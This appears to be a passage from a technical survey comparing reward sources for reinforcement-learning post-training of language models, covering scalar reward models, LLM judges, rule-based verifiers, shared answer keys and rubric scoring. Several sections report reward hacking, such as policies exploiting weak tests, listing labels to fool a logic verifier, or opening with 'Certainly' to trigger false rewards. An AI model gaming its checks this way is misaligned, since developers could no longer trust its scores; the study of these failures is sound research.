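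For conversation, the prompts mattered as much as the reward. Replacing the rules with the scalar model on competition problems raised the AlpacaEval score by only 4.4 points, probably because these problems give the policy few chances to show the qualities a chat benchmark measures.

Chat training most likely improved mathematics because the base model could already solve many of these problems, and a short training run made it do so more reliably. With 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the base model solved 33% of them, the chat-trained policy 37% and the policy trained with rules 39%, so their scores were much closer than with a single attempt. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong preference model may also detect some correct reasoning. Both explanations apply to short runs on small models, with responses of at most 3,072 tokens, so they do not show that a scalar reward model could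 replace the answer key in a recipe like Olmo 3 Think's, where the policy learns to reason at length.

The gains in conversation hold up fairly well. Replacing the evaluation judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, with Gemini 3.8 Flash lowered all the scores but did not change their order. With Gemini as judge, the chat-trained policy scored 21.9 on AlpacaEval 2, and the policy trained on mathematics with rules scored 8.9. The chat-trained policy wrote longer answers, with a median of 729 tokens on AlpacaEval against about 440 for the policies trained with verifiers, but correcting for length and formatting lowered its Arena-Hard score only from 79.4 to 77.0. The same pattern appeared with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and with a small Llama model.

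Yin and colleagues also tried two smaller Skywork-Reward-V2 models, built on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. Arena-Hard scores stayed about the same and AlpacaEval scores fell to around 54, still far above the results with verifiers. They conclude that the finding does not depend on one reward model. But all three reward models were trained on the same preference data, so a bias in those labels could have affected all three runs.

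The half-and-half runs suggest a practical reason for keeping a scalar model. To mix the two kinds of reward, the team divided the scalar model's scores by 20, which brought them closer to the verifier's scale. A developer who scores everything with one scalar model doesn't have to choose how to rescale the scores. Training in sequence also avoids this choice. Training with rules on mathematics and then with the scalar model on chat gave 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval.

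### Scalar reward models and judges on the same policy

Aggarwal and colleagues, unlike Yin's group, trained against an LLM judge, using Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that Alibaba had already post-trained heavily. They ran GRPO on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers a rule-based verifier could not reliably check. The table gives the average score on five mathematics competitions and the score on a set of physics problems whose answers are expressions such as equations.

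| Source of the reward | Kind | Sees reference answer | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Athene-RM-8B | Scalar | No | 29.8 | 13.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | No | 36.0 | 16.9 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Scalar | No | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Prompted judge | No | 35.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Prompted judge | No | 38.8 | 17.8 |
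| Qwen3-32B | Prompted judge | No | 41.9 | 16.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Prompted judge | No | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge | Trained judge | No | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| math-verify | Rules | Yes | 35.7 | 16.0 |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | Model-based verifier | Yes | 37.7 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge | Trained judge | Yes | 43.2 | 19.4 |

Training against the scalar models barely helped here, and training against Athene made the policy worse. The trained judge raised the mathematics average by eight points without using a reference answer. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge's ability to reason before scoring.

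That explanation is plausible, but the best judge has 32 billion parameters and the scalar models have only 7 or 8 billion. The closest match in the table is between the Skywork model and the prompted Llama judge, both based on Llama 3.1 8B. Their mathematics results are nearly the same, so writing out a verdict made little difference there. But Qwen3-1.7B, which is smaller than any of the scalar models, did better than all of them when it judged its own responses. This suggests that the underlying model's skill at mathematical reasoning matters a great deal, and that a written verdict helps mainly when the model has that skill. The experiment did not include a scalar reward model built on Qwen3-32B, which would separate the effect of the underlying model from that of the written verdict.

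On a separate set of problems that rules can check, the mathematics average was 37.3 after training with the Skywork model, 39.6 with math-verify and 41.2 with the trained judge, which again had no reference answers. In Yin's experiments, rules and the scalar model had been nearly equal. The results probably differ because training started from different kinds of model. Almost any sensible reward can produce the easy gains available to a raw base model, while a policy that has already been through heavy post-training needs a more accurate signal.

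The scalar models did much better in conversation. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 real chat prompts, using an untrained copy of the same model as a judge to compare its responses in pairs. With the policy's reasoning mode on, training with the judge raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 37.5 to 43.9, and training with the Skywork scalar model raised it to 43.0. With reasoning off, the policy scored 41.4 when trained with the judge and 37.7 with the best scalar model. Athene, which had made the policy worse at mathematics, did slightly better than the judge on creative writing with reasoning on, but the difference was within the margin of error.

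The trained judge was also specific to its policy. The team sampled responses from Qwen3-1.7B, had GPT-OSS-120B mark them right or wrong, and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B to give the same marks. When the training responses came from a different model, the mathematics average was 41.1 or 40.4, slightly below the result with the untrained Qwen3-32B. If this holds more widely, developers will gain less from sharing trained judges than they did from sharing scalar checkpoints. They may still share the model a judge starts from and the model that marks its training data.

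A small verifier is also a risky compromise. In another experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems with complex answers such as matrices and piecewise functions. With general-verifier as the reward, the average score over several benchmarks fell from 13.3 to 9.5, even though it had agreed with human graders on 83% of a set of difficult test cases. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the average rose to 31.8.

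### What a judge costs

A scalar reward model scores a response in one forward pass, while an LLM judge also writes out its reasoning, which takes another pass for each token. Generating this reasoning accounts for most of the extra time, because the hardware processes all the input tokens together.

In Yin's two training runs on mathematics prompts, using a reward model with twice as many parameters as the policy added about 15% to training time. Training took 2.6 hours with rule-based rewards and 3.0 hours with the Skywork reward model. Both runs used the same problems in the same order on the same eight GPUs.

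LLM judges take up far more hardware than scalar reward models. In *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned how they divided a GPU cluster for four pairings of policy and judge. In all four, the best fixed division gave judging as many GPUs as generating responses. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, 12 of the 32 GPUs were used for generating responses, 12 for judging them and 8 for updating the policy.

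Their token limits show what a judge can add to a single training step. They allowed up to 2,000 tokens for a prompt, 15,000 for a response and 20,000 for a verdict. Suppose a step has 32 prompts with eight responses each, as in Aggarwal's runs, which makes 256 responses. At the limits:

- The policy writes 256 × 15,000 = 3.84 million tokens.
- A scalar reward model reads 256 × 17,000 = 4.35 million tokens and writes none.
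- A judge reads the same 4.35 million tokens and writes 256 × 20,000 = 5.12 million.

The judge therefore raises the number of tokens written from 3.84 million to 8.96 million, a factor of 2.3. These totals are upper limits because real responses and verdicts are usually shorter than the maximum length, but the example counts only one verdict per response. Comparing every pair of eight responses in both orders takes 56 verdicts per prompt instead of eight. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a method that compares one randomly chosen response with each of the others and needs 14. The arithmetic per token also grows with the judge's size. A 32-billion-parameter judge does roughly 19 times as much per token as a 1.7-billion-parameter policy.

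Better scheduling can recover some of this by reducing the time hardware sits idle, although the judge still has to write its verdicts. Zhao and colleagues built a system that moves GPUs between writing, judging and training as the workload changes. It processed 1.5 to 1.95 times as many tokens per second as the best fixed division of GPUs into separate groups, and one run took about 30 hours to reach a level that had taken the older arrangements more than 50.

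Cost largely explains who still uses scalar reward models. Each of Yin's runs took 20 to 27 GPU-hours on a single machine. Aggarwal and colleagues used 128 GPUs to train each 32-billion-parameter judge and 64 to train the policy, which few university groups could afford. Even Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), who had backing from ByteDance, chose to develop a scalar model in *BaseReward* because it was simpler and cheaper to run during reinforcement learning. They had compared kinds of reward model for systems that handle images as well as text, using the same preference data for each. The best generative model averaged 76.8 over two benchmarks and the scalar one 70.0, with large gaps on coding and safety, but they expected more training data in those two areas to make up much of the difference.

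### Whether one number is enough

Some researchers think scalar rewards are wrong in principle, regardless of cost. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call them structurally inadequate in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics. They argue that a single score merges many aspects of quality without showing which were good or bad, and they propose judging each response against explicit criteria instead.

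This argument has some experimental support. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) turned each instruction into a checklist, with an LLM judge scoring some items and a program checking others. Chen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that checklists consistently beat scalar reward models. Neither Yin's group nor Aggarwal's trained against a checklist, so their results do not contradict that claim. Checklists also have an advantage when an instruction contains definite requirements, because a program can count words exactly, while a scalar model has to estimate from its training whether the response is too long.

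The theoretical case against scalar models is weaker. Chen and colleagues rely partly on a proof by Gupta and colleagues (2025) that, for any fixed and finite set of criteria, there is some true reward function that the criteria don't predict at all. But a fixed set of criteria is a rubric, and later in the survey they use the same proof to show the limits of rubrics. The proof applies to a scalar model only in the sense that any fixed way of scoring is useless for some conceivable goal, which doesn't show how well a particular model predicts what users want. Chen and colleagues conclude from the proof that the criteria should vary with the task. Scalar models can already do a version of this, since they score each response in light of its prompt, and ArmoRM also weights its ratings differently for each prompt.

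They also cite Zhang and colleagues (2026), who found that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring responses. If a reward model doesn't reliably score excellent responses above merely good ones, training will push the policy towards whatever accidental features raise the score. This is a serious objection to long training runs, and Yin's experiments don't answer it. Their chat scores were still rising when training stopped, so the policies may not have reached the point where such errors do the most harm. NVIDIA trained much larger policies and reported that these policies exploited weaknesses in the reward model. The survey acknowledges that rubrics have a similar problem, since two responses that meet every criterion get the same score even if one is much better.

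The criticism of using a single number also applies to rubric rewards, because the usual training algorithms need one reward for each response. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for a correct answer, 2 for citing a source and 1 for being brief. A correct response that is long and cites nothing scores 3 out of 6. A wrong response that is brief and cites a source gets the same score, so the reward does not favor the correct one.

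With a rubric, however, the developer can read the separate verdicts to see what went wrong and can give correctness more weight. A scalar model's score doesn't show what went wrong. Some newer methods also keep the criteria separate for longer. Chen and colleagues describe one such method, PAPO (Tan and colleagues, 2026), which compares the responses in a group on each criterion separately before combining the results, so that a criterion with widely spread scores does not dominate the others. The policy still receives a single combined signal for each response, but the developer has more control over how the criteria contribute to it.

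## Do rule-based verifiers remove the shared component or replace it with another?

Developers who train with the same rule-based verifier share its code, and often an answer key or a set of tests, instead of a reward model's weights. Whether this is better depends on how often the code and keys are wrong and how their errors affect the policy being trained.

### Checking mathematics

A mathematics verifier first extracts the final answer from the response, usually the last expression in a marked box. If there is no box, it may look for a phrase such as "the answer is" or take the last line. It then normalises the answer by removing differences that have no mathematical meaning, such as extra spaces or a different command for the same fraction in LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models write formulas. Finally, it compares the result with the answer key. A thorough verifier accepts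 the answer if the two strings are identical, if both are numbers that agree within a small tolerance, or if an algebra package such as SymPy can show that the two expressions are equal.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give an example of a correct answer in an unexpected form. The key contains (6 − e²)/(6e²) and the model answers 1/e² − 1/6. The two are equal, since 6/(6e²) − e²/(6e²) = 1/e² − 1/6, but the strings differ even after removing spaces, so a verifier that only compares strings gives a reward of 0. A verifier would accept the answer if it computed both values, which are about −0.0313, or if it subtracted one expression from the other and simplified the difference to 0.

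Suppose the policy writes four correct responses to this problem, three in the key's form and one in the other form. The string-matching verifier scores them 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so under GRPO the advantages are about +0.58 for each of the first three and −1.73 for the fourth. The fourth response is also correct, but it gets a negative advantage three times the size of the positive advantage each of the others gets.

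Many rejections of correct answers result from formatting rather than algebra. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning and counted how many each of four verifiers accepted. Two were configurations of Math-Verify, Hugging Face's open-source answer checker. The default LaTeX configuration accepted 79.9% and the one for plain expressions accepted 53.8%, although Xin scored each verifier only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures. For example, it accepted the fraction ½ written in LaTeX but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Real policies don't write all these variants equally often, so the percentages are not error rates for a training run.

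One of the other verifiers made the opposite error and accepted wrong answers. It accepted any number within 0.01% of the key, so it accepted 10,001 when the key was 10,000. Among the answers it could process, it accepted every off-by-one answer when the key was 10,000 or more and none when the key was smaller.

False acceptances like these are rare in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites measurements in which at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct. The same checkers missed 7% to 14% of the correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science, where answers are more often phrases or quantities with units.

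The choice of rules may make little difference when answers are simple. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, collected 24,998 groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B and computed their advantages under four sets of rules, from exact string matching to one that also handles fractions and percentages. Switching between any two sets changed the sign of at least one advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. These rules were simpler than Math-Verify, and most responses ended in a clean, boxed answer.

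### Running code

For a programming task, the verifier runs the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a faulty program can do. The reward may be 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, or it may be the fraction of tests that pass.

Tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs, because a few examples can't cover every input. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and all the tests use positive numbers. A program that starts from 0 and keeps any larger number it finds will pass them all, but it returns 0 for the list −3, −1. Every project that uses those tests will accept this program every time.

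Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such gaps affect training. The experiment used MBPP, a public set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 automatically generated tests to each problem. Zhang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 problems for 400 steps. One group got its reward from the original tests and the other from the extra ones, with five random seeds per group.

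The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on held-out problems, the policies trained with the extra tests were only 0.20 points ahead, and Zhang put the upper bound on the gap at 0.75 points. The original tests had rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the extra tests. An audit found that about 48% of these programs were wrong; in the other cases, the tests were at fault. The share of such programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. Zhang takes this to mean that training selected errors the model was already making and did not teach it to exploit the tests.

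That is reassuring about small models and short runs, but a stronger policy has more ways to find gaps in the verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, in which a program that searched for weaknesses got a known-incorrect repair past the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. No study has measured how these false passes affect training on such tasks.

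### Checking instructions

The third common use is checking explicit constraints, such as "use at least 300 words", "do not use commas" or "answer in valid JSON". The developer writes a function for each type of constraint and attaches its settings to the prompt. For a prompt that asks for at least 300 words in lower case, the verifier calls one function to count the words and another to look for capital letters, and combines the results into a reward.

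Even these functions depend on small decisions. A function that splits text at spaces counts "well-known" as one word, while one that splits at punctuation counts two, so a response near a word limit can pass one check and fail the other. A more serious problem is that the functions check only the constraints the developer specified. A response with no commas passes the comma check even if it is nonsense. When the Olmo 3 team trained only on prompts of this kind, the policy handled constraints better but its chat score fell, which is consistent with this problem.

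Gupta and Joshi treat this as a general pattern. Rules that compare a response with a full answer mostly err by rejecting good responses, while rules that check only a related property can accept bad ones. They cite a logic benchmark in which models must work out a general rule from examples. Its verifier checks only whether the predicted labels are right. Models trained with this verifier learned to list the labels one by one instead, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

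### What projects share

Several projects use Math-Verify for different purposes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) used it to compute rewards, and *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used it to filter training data for a verifier model. Aggarwal's group trained against it as a baseline. The TRL training library includes a ready-made accuracy reward that calls Math-Verify. The veRL library has a default scoring function that selects a checker by dataset name. Math-Verify itself relies on SymPy, which the Olmo 3 team used to compare answers.

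Some developers now publish verifier suites, which bundle tasks, answer keys or tests, and checking code. NVIDIA released many of the training environments for its Nemotron 3 models in NeMo Gym, an open-source library in which each environment has its own verification function. One of its mathematics environments checks answers with Math-Verify and can send rejected answers to an LLM judge. The company Prime Intellect runs a public Environments Hub, where anyone can upload an environment or install someone else's. A developer who installs an environment gets its tasks, its answer key or tests, and any bugs it contains.

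Constraint checkers are shared in much the same way. Google's IFEval benchmark defined 25 types of constraint in 2023, with a checking function for each, and Tülu 3 reused those types for RLVR. The Allen Institute later built IFBench, with 58 new test constraints, because it found that many models had overfitted to the small set in IFEval. It also wrote 29 new training constraints and used them with IFEval's to train Olmo 3.

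Problem sets probably matter more than any of this code, because each one comes with an answer key. DAPO-Math has about 17,000 competition problems whose answers were all converted to whole numbers, which avoids most of the formatting trouble that Xin found. The Olmo 3 team drew on DAPO-Math and Open-Reasoner-Zero, another public collection, for its mathematics prompts, and NVIDIA used the DAPO problems for Nemotron 3 Nano. An error in the DAPO key could therefore have affected the training of both Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Nano.

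Nobody seems to have counted how many training runs use each package or problem set, so we can't compute the concentration index C for them. A count by package name could also mislead. In Xin's audit, the two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten answers. A separate SymPy-based verifier and a string normaliser from DeepSeek's mathematics work disagreed on only 0.4% of the answers for which both returned a verdict. Two developers who both report using Math-Verify may therefore be training with quite different rewards, while two who name different tools may be using nearly the same one. (The SymPy-based verifier crashed or failed to return a verdict on about 13% of the answers, and how a training run scores those cases is another choice that papers seldom report.)

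### Keys and tests that language models write

Language models generate much of the material that rules check against, such as tests for Olmo 3 coding problems. In the audit of software repairs that Gupta and Joshi cite, language models also wrote new tests to close gaps in the existing ones, but 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Weak tests usually make the opposite error, accepting incorrect solutions.

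It is hard to see such influences in a finished dataset, but Liu and colleagues describe each step for CompassVerifier, a family of models that check answers, and for its companion benchmark, VerifierBench. They began with more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models to questions with reference answers, and then labelled them in stages:

1. Three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes judged each response without writing out any reasoning. For mathematics, Math-Verify also voted. Liu's group discarded every response on which all the judges agreed, on the grounds that such cases were too easy to be useful.
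2. DeepSeek-V3 judged the remaining responses several times, with a different prompt each time. The responses on which its verdicts agreed became training data.
3. Human annotators settled most of the cases that were still in dispute, and the most useful of these went into the benchmark.

DeepSeek-V3 also wrote alternative forms of the reference formulas, which an algebra package checked for equivalence.

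A developer who trains a policy with CompassVerifier is therefore relying largely on DeepSeek-V3's judgement of what counts as a match. If DeepSeek-V3 makes the same mistake under every prompt, the wrong label enters the training data as correct. To reduce this risk, Liu and colleagues had experts check 5,000 of the labelled examples, then used the errors they found to write further training data. A less obvious problem arises in the first stage. If all three Qwen2.5 models make the same mistake on a response, the pipeline discards the response as easy, and it never reaches the training data or the benchmark. The benchmark therefore omits errors that one model family shares, which we would want it to detect.

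### Model-based verifiers and their ancestry

Developers use model-based verifiers such as CompassVerifier where rules reject too many correct answers. The best known is probably general-verifier, which the research group TIGER-Lab trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on labels generated by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. According to Liu and colleagues, another family, xVerify, learned from GPT-4o. These three verifiers therefore have different teachers, but there is less variety in model family, since both general-verifier and a 7-billion-parameter verifier from Tencent are built on Qwen2.5.

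*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared rules, general language models and specialised verifiers. Each test item has a question, a reference answer and one response, which at least two people labelled correct or incorrect. Half the responses in the standard set are correct. The hard set contains responses on which five strong language models had split three to two, and 70.9% are incorrect. The last row of the table shows the score of a verifier that rejects every response.

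| Verifier | Kind | Standard set (%) | Hard set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | Rules | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| xVerify-8B-I | Specialised model | 92.0 | 83.1 |
| CompassVerifier-3B | Specialised model | 90.0 | 84.6 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | Specialised model | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | General model | 81.1 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | General model | 95.8 | 71.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model | 95.9 | 87.9 |
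| Reject every response | None | 50.0 | 70.9 |

Math-Verify does badly on the standard set mainly because half of the items are multiple-choice questions or short phrases, which it was not designed for. On numerical answers it scores 85.6%. On the hard set it scores 76.0%, which is higher than several language models but only five points above what a verifier would get by rejecting every answer. The hard set is unfair to Qwen3-32B, because its items were chosen based on disagreements among five models, including Qwen3-32B.

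A model-based verifier relies heavily on the reference answer. Without it, the verifier has to judge whether the solution is right, which may be as hard as solving the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers rejected fewer wrong responses as the model writing them became stronger, with the share falling from 68% to 17%. A capable judge can sometimes do without a reference. The 32-billion-parameter judge that Aggarwal's group trained did as well without one as with one. But a developer with a small verifier probably still needs reference answers, and so comes to depend on a model as well as on those answers.

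Model-based verifiers improve training much less than their benchmark scores suggest. For Step 3.5 Flash, StepFun reported an average gain of 2.0% on science and mathematics tasks from using a model-based verifier instead of plain Math-Verify. Gupta and Joshi list similar figures. One method, which consults a 1.5-billion-parameter model only when the rules reject an answer, added 2.6 to 2.8 points. Another combination of rules and a model added 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. Replacing Math-Verify with xVerify added only 0.8 points. One likely reason is that policies learn to write answers in a form the rules accept, so many false rejections disappear during training anyway. A poor model-based verifier can also make a policy worse. When Aggarwal's group trained a policy with general-verifier, the policy's average score fell. Some model-based verifiers also accept nearly empty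 responses.

### How much do errors matter?

The experiments in two 2026 papers conflict less than the papers' titles do, because the two groups varied different things. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues) describes post-training as robust to erroneous rewards, while Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive.

Plesner's group trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using rewards from language models that marked each response against a rubric. The group compared 12 language models as verifiers, without adding artificial errors or setting a noise rate. It used F1 to measure each verifier's agreement with three expensive reference judges. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a verifier accepts what the judges reject or rejects what they accept. The same three judges also scored the trained policies.

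Verifiers that agreed more closely with the reference judges did not reliably produce better policies. gpt-oss-20b agreed with them more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but on one medical test the policy trained with gpt-oss-20b scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the one trained with Grok 4.20. Gemma 4 26B came within 0.010 of the best verifier on average, at an estimated cost of $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133.20 for one of the reference judges. But Plesner's group chose Gemma after seeing the results, and some other verifiers made policies worse. The 1.7-billion-parameter policy ended up well below its starting score when trained with LFM2 24B, which had an F1 of 0.54. Qwen3 8B also made a policy worse, despite an F1 of about 0.76. The results support choosing a cheap verifier from among the good ones, but they don't show that any cheap verifier will do. They also provide little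 evidence about rule-based verifiers, which the group did not test.

Zhu and Kang kept the verifier fixed and put wrong answers in the key, using a public set of mathematics problems whose answers earlier researchers had replaced with a model's mistakes. Those researchers had found that a policy could learn almost as well from this entirely "wrong" key as from a correct one. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16.4% of the "wrong" answers were right. In some cases the original key listed only one of several valid answers, and in others the equivalence check had failed to recognise a match, so verifier errors had contaminated the data.

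They removed those cases and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. Training with an entirely wrong answer key gave 9.0 points lower accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark than training with correct answers. Averaged over several benchmarks, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. Algorithms designed to tolerate noise did not help much. In a second experiment, Zhu and Kang checked 600 problems from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found and corrected errors in 372 of them (62%). Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original sample than on the corrected one.

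An answer key with one wrong answer in ten therefore lowers a policy's score by a point or two, while a key with mostly wrong answers removes much of the improvement the policy would have made. This is less alarming than the title suggests, but the BIRD result shows that a public dataset can have far more errors than its users assume.

### Random errors and shared errors

The earlier paper by Plesner and two co-authors shows why policies can tolerate a good deal of random error. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and, with probability p, reversed the test results for a whole group of responses. Reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage, so a response with a true advantage A receives A with probability 1 − p and −A with probability p:

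expected advantage = (1 − p) · A − p · A = (1 − 2p) · A

If p is 0.2, the expected advantage is 0.6A, so the policy still moves in the right direction on average, but more slowly. In the experiment, the average score stayed within one point of the noise-free score up to p = 0.2, although the margins of error allow for a larger loss, and it fell substantially at p = 0.4. Errors in the rewards for individual responses did more damage. Reversing the rewards for 10% of responses lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. Tolerance also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which a Qwen model learned well with 40% of rewards reversed, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the usual estimates of tolerance may be too optimistic for other model families.

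The calculation works because the experimenters drew new errors each time the policy saw a problem. A wrong answer key instead gives 0 to the correct answer and 1 to one particular wrong answer on every attempt. For those two answers, p is effectively 1 and the expected advantage has the wrong sign, however accurate the rest of the key is. Software also repeats its errors, so if Math-Verify rejects an answer because of a full stop, it will reject the same answer again at the next step.

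In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added consistent errors to a perfect verifier for arithmetic problems. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the policy stopped using that format and eventually reached about the same accuracy as it did without the errors. Even a verifier that rejected every correct answer in English only delayed training, because a Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese.

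Consistent false acceptances were much worse. In one run, the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". The policy learned to open with it, earned full reward whether or not the answer was right, and stopped improving at a mediocre level. When the trigger was "python", accuracy fell to almost zero because the policy began writing code-like text and making up its output. The difference depends on how often the policy already produces the trigger and on whether responses containing it tend to be better or worse than average. The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of harm. A verifier that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct value did less harm than one that accepted them on only one side, although the second accepted fewer wrong answers.

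A verifier's errors also cluster by prompt, which the average error rate does not show. In Xin's study of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation between a verifier's errors on responses to the same prompt was 0.53. A group of eight responses is then equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, under a standard formula from survey statistics, 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53). Sampling more responses to the same prompt therefore does little to average out the errors. Xin points out that part of the correlation may arise because some prompts are harder than others.

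These results explain why an error is more serious when developers share it. If twenty developers use separate verifiers that each make random errors on 5% of responses, the errors differ between runs and partly cancel within each run, so nothing pushes the policies toward the same fault. If the 5% instead comes from one bug in a package that all twenty use, the bug pushes every policy toward the same fault, even though the error rate is no higher. Benchmarks may not reveal that fault, because researchers often grade them with the same packages. A verifier that accepts 10,001 in training when the correct answer is 10,000 will also accept it in the test.

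For mathematics-checking packages, the shared fault is likely to be mild. Most of their errors are false rejections, which lead policies to share a habit such as always putting the answer in a box. Wrong answer keys and weak tests are more worrying because they reward specific wrong answers, and switching to a better checking package will not remove them.

Shared rules have a clear advantage over a shared scalar reward model because outsiders can find and repair the rules' faults. Skywork-Reward could only offset ArmoRM's bias with hand-picked constants. Xin's audit needed no human labels and ran on ordinary processors, and making a verifier handle a trailing full stop takes only a small code change. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and used them to predict fairly accurately which tests would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.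 Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the reward that wrong programs would have earned.

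## How do LLM judges and rubrics produce a reward, and which models do the judging?

A program usually can't check responses to requests for medical advice, explanations or help with a letter, so developers use an LLM judge instead. The judge writes text, but the training algorithm needs one number per response, so every recipe must convert the text into a number.

### From a verdict to a number

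The simplest way to produce a reward is to ask the judge for a rating. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method as a baseline in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The judge reads a question and a response and rates the response from 1 to 10, and the training code rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. One weakness is that many responses get the same rating. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a paper on their open-source grading software, cite earlier evidence that direct scores can cluster at one value, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. If every response in a GRPO group gets the same rating, the policy learns nothing from that group.

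In a pairwise comparison, the judge decides which of two responses is better. The order of the responses can affect the verdict, so careful developers ask twice, swapping the order. When Jia, Yang and colleagues tested judges on benchmarks in *Open Rubric System* (2026), they accepted a preference only if both verdicts agreed, and otherwise recorded a tie. A comparison also doesn't give either response a reward of its own. Jia's team solved this with the method that Aggarwal's team describes, in which each response's reward depends on how it compares with one drawn at random from the group of responses.

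With a rubric, the judge gives a separate verdict on each of several criteria written for that prompt. The usual reward is the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight of all of them:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the judge finds that the response satisfies it and 0 if not. Suppose a parent asks about medicine for a feverish child. The rubric gives 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor and 2 for plain language. A response with the correct dose in plain language, but no advice about seeing a doctor, earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the judge misreads the dose and marks the first criterion as failed, the same response earns 2/10 = 0.2. (With a single criterion that a program checks, the formula reduces to an ordinary verifiable reward, as Gunjal's group points out.)

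Giving a criterion a low weight does not necessarily limit the effect of such mistakes. Suppose the policy writes four responses that all deserve 0.7, and the judge misreads the dose in one of them. The rewards are 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2, and standard GRPO turns them into advantages of about +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the fourth. If the judge had instead misread the criterion on plain language, which is worth only 2 points, the fourth reward would be 0.5, but the advantages would be the same because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Versions without this division, such as Olmo 3's, preserve the difference between a large mistake and a small one.

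Misreadings are probably frequent. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade students' answers to university chemistry questions against yes-or-no criteria. It agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of 819 decisions, and on 80.7% when the prompt included five graded examples. If a judge is wrong on 20% of criteria and its errors are independent, it will make at least one error on a seven-criterion rubric 79% of the time (1 − 0.8⁷). *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for one kind of misreading, in which a judge gives a high score on a criterion even though the response lacks the information the criterion asks for.

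Some researchers use other formulas. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives every criterion the same weight, so the reward is the fraction of criteria satisfied. *EvoRubrics* (2026) allows negative weights for faults and divides by the sum of the positive weights only. Suppose the fever rubric also subtracted 4 points for recommending an unnecessary drug. If the response in the example made that mistake, it would earn (5 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.3. The *Autorubric* software uses the same formula but raises any negative score to 0, so two responses can both earn 0 even if one is much worse.

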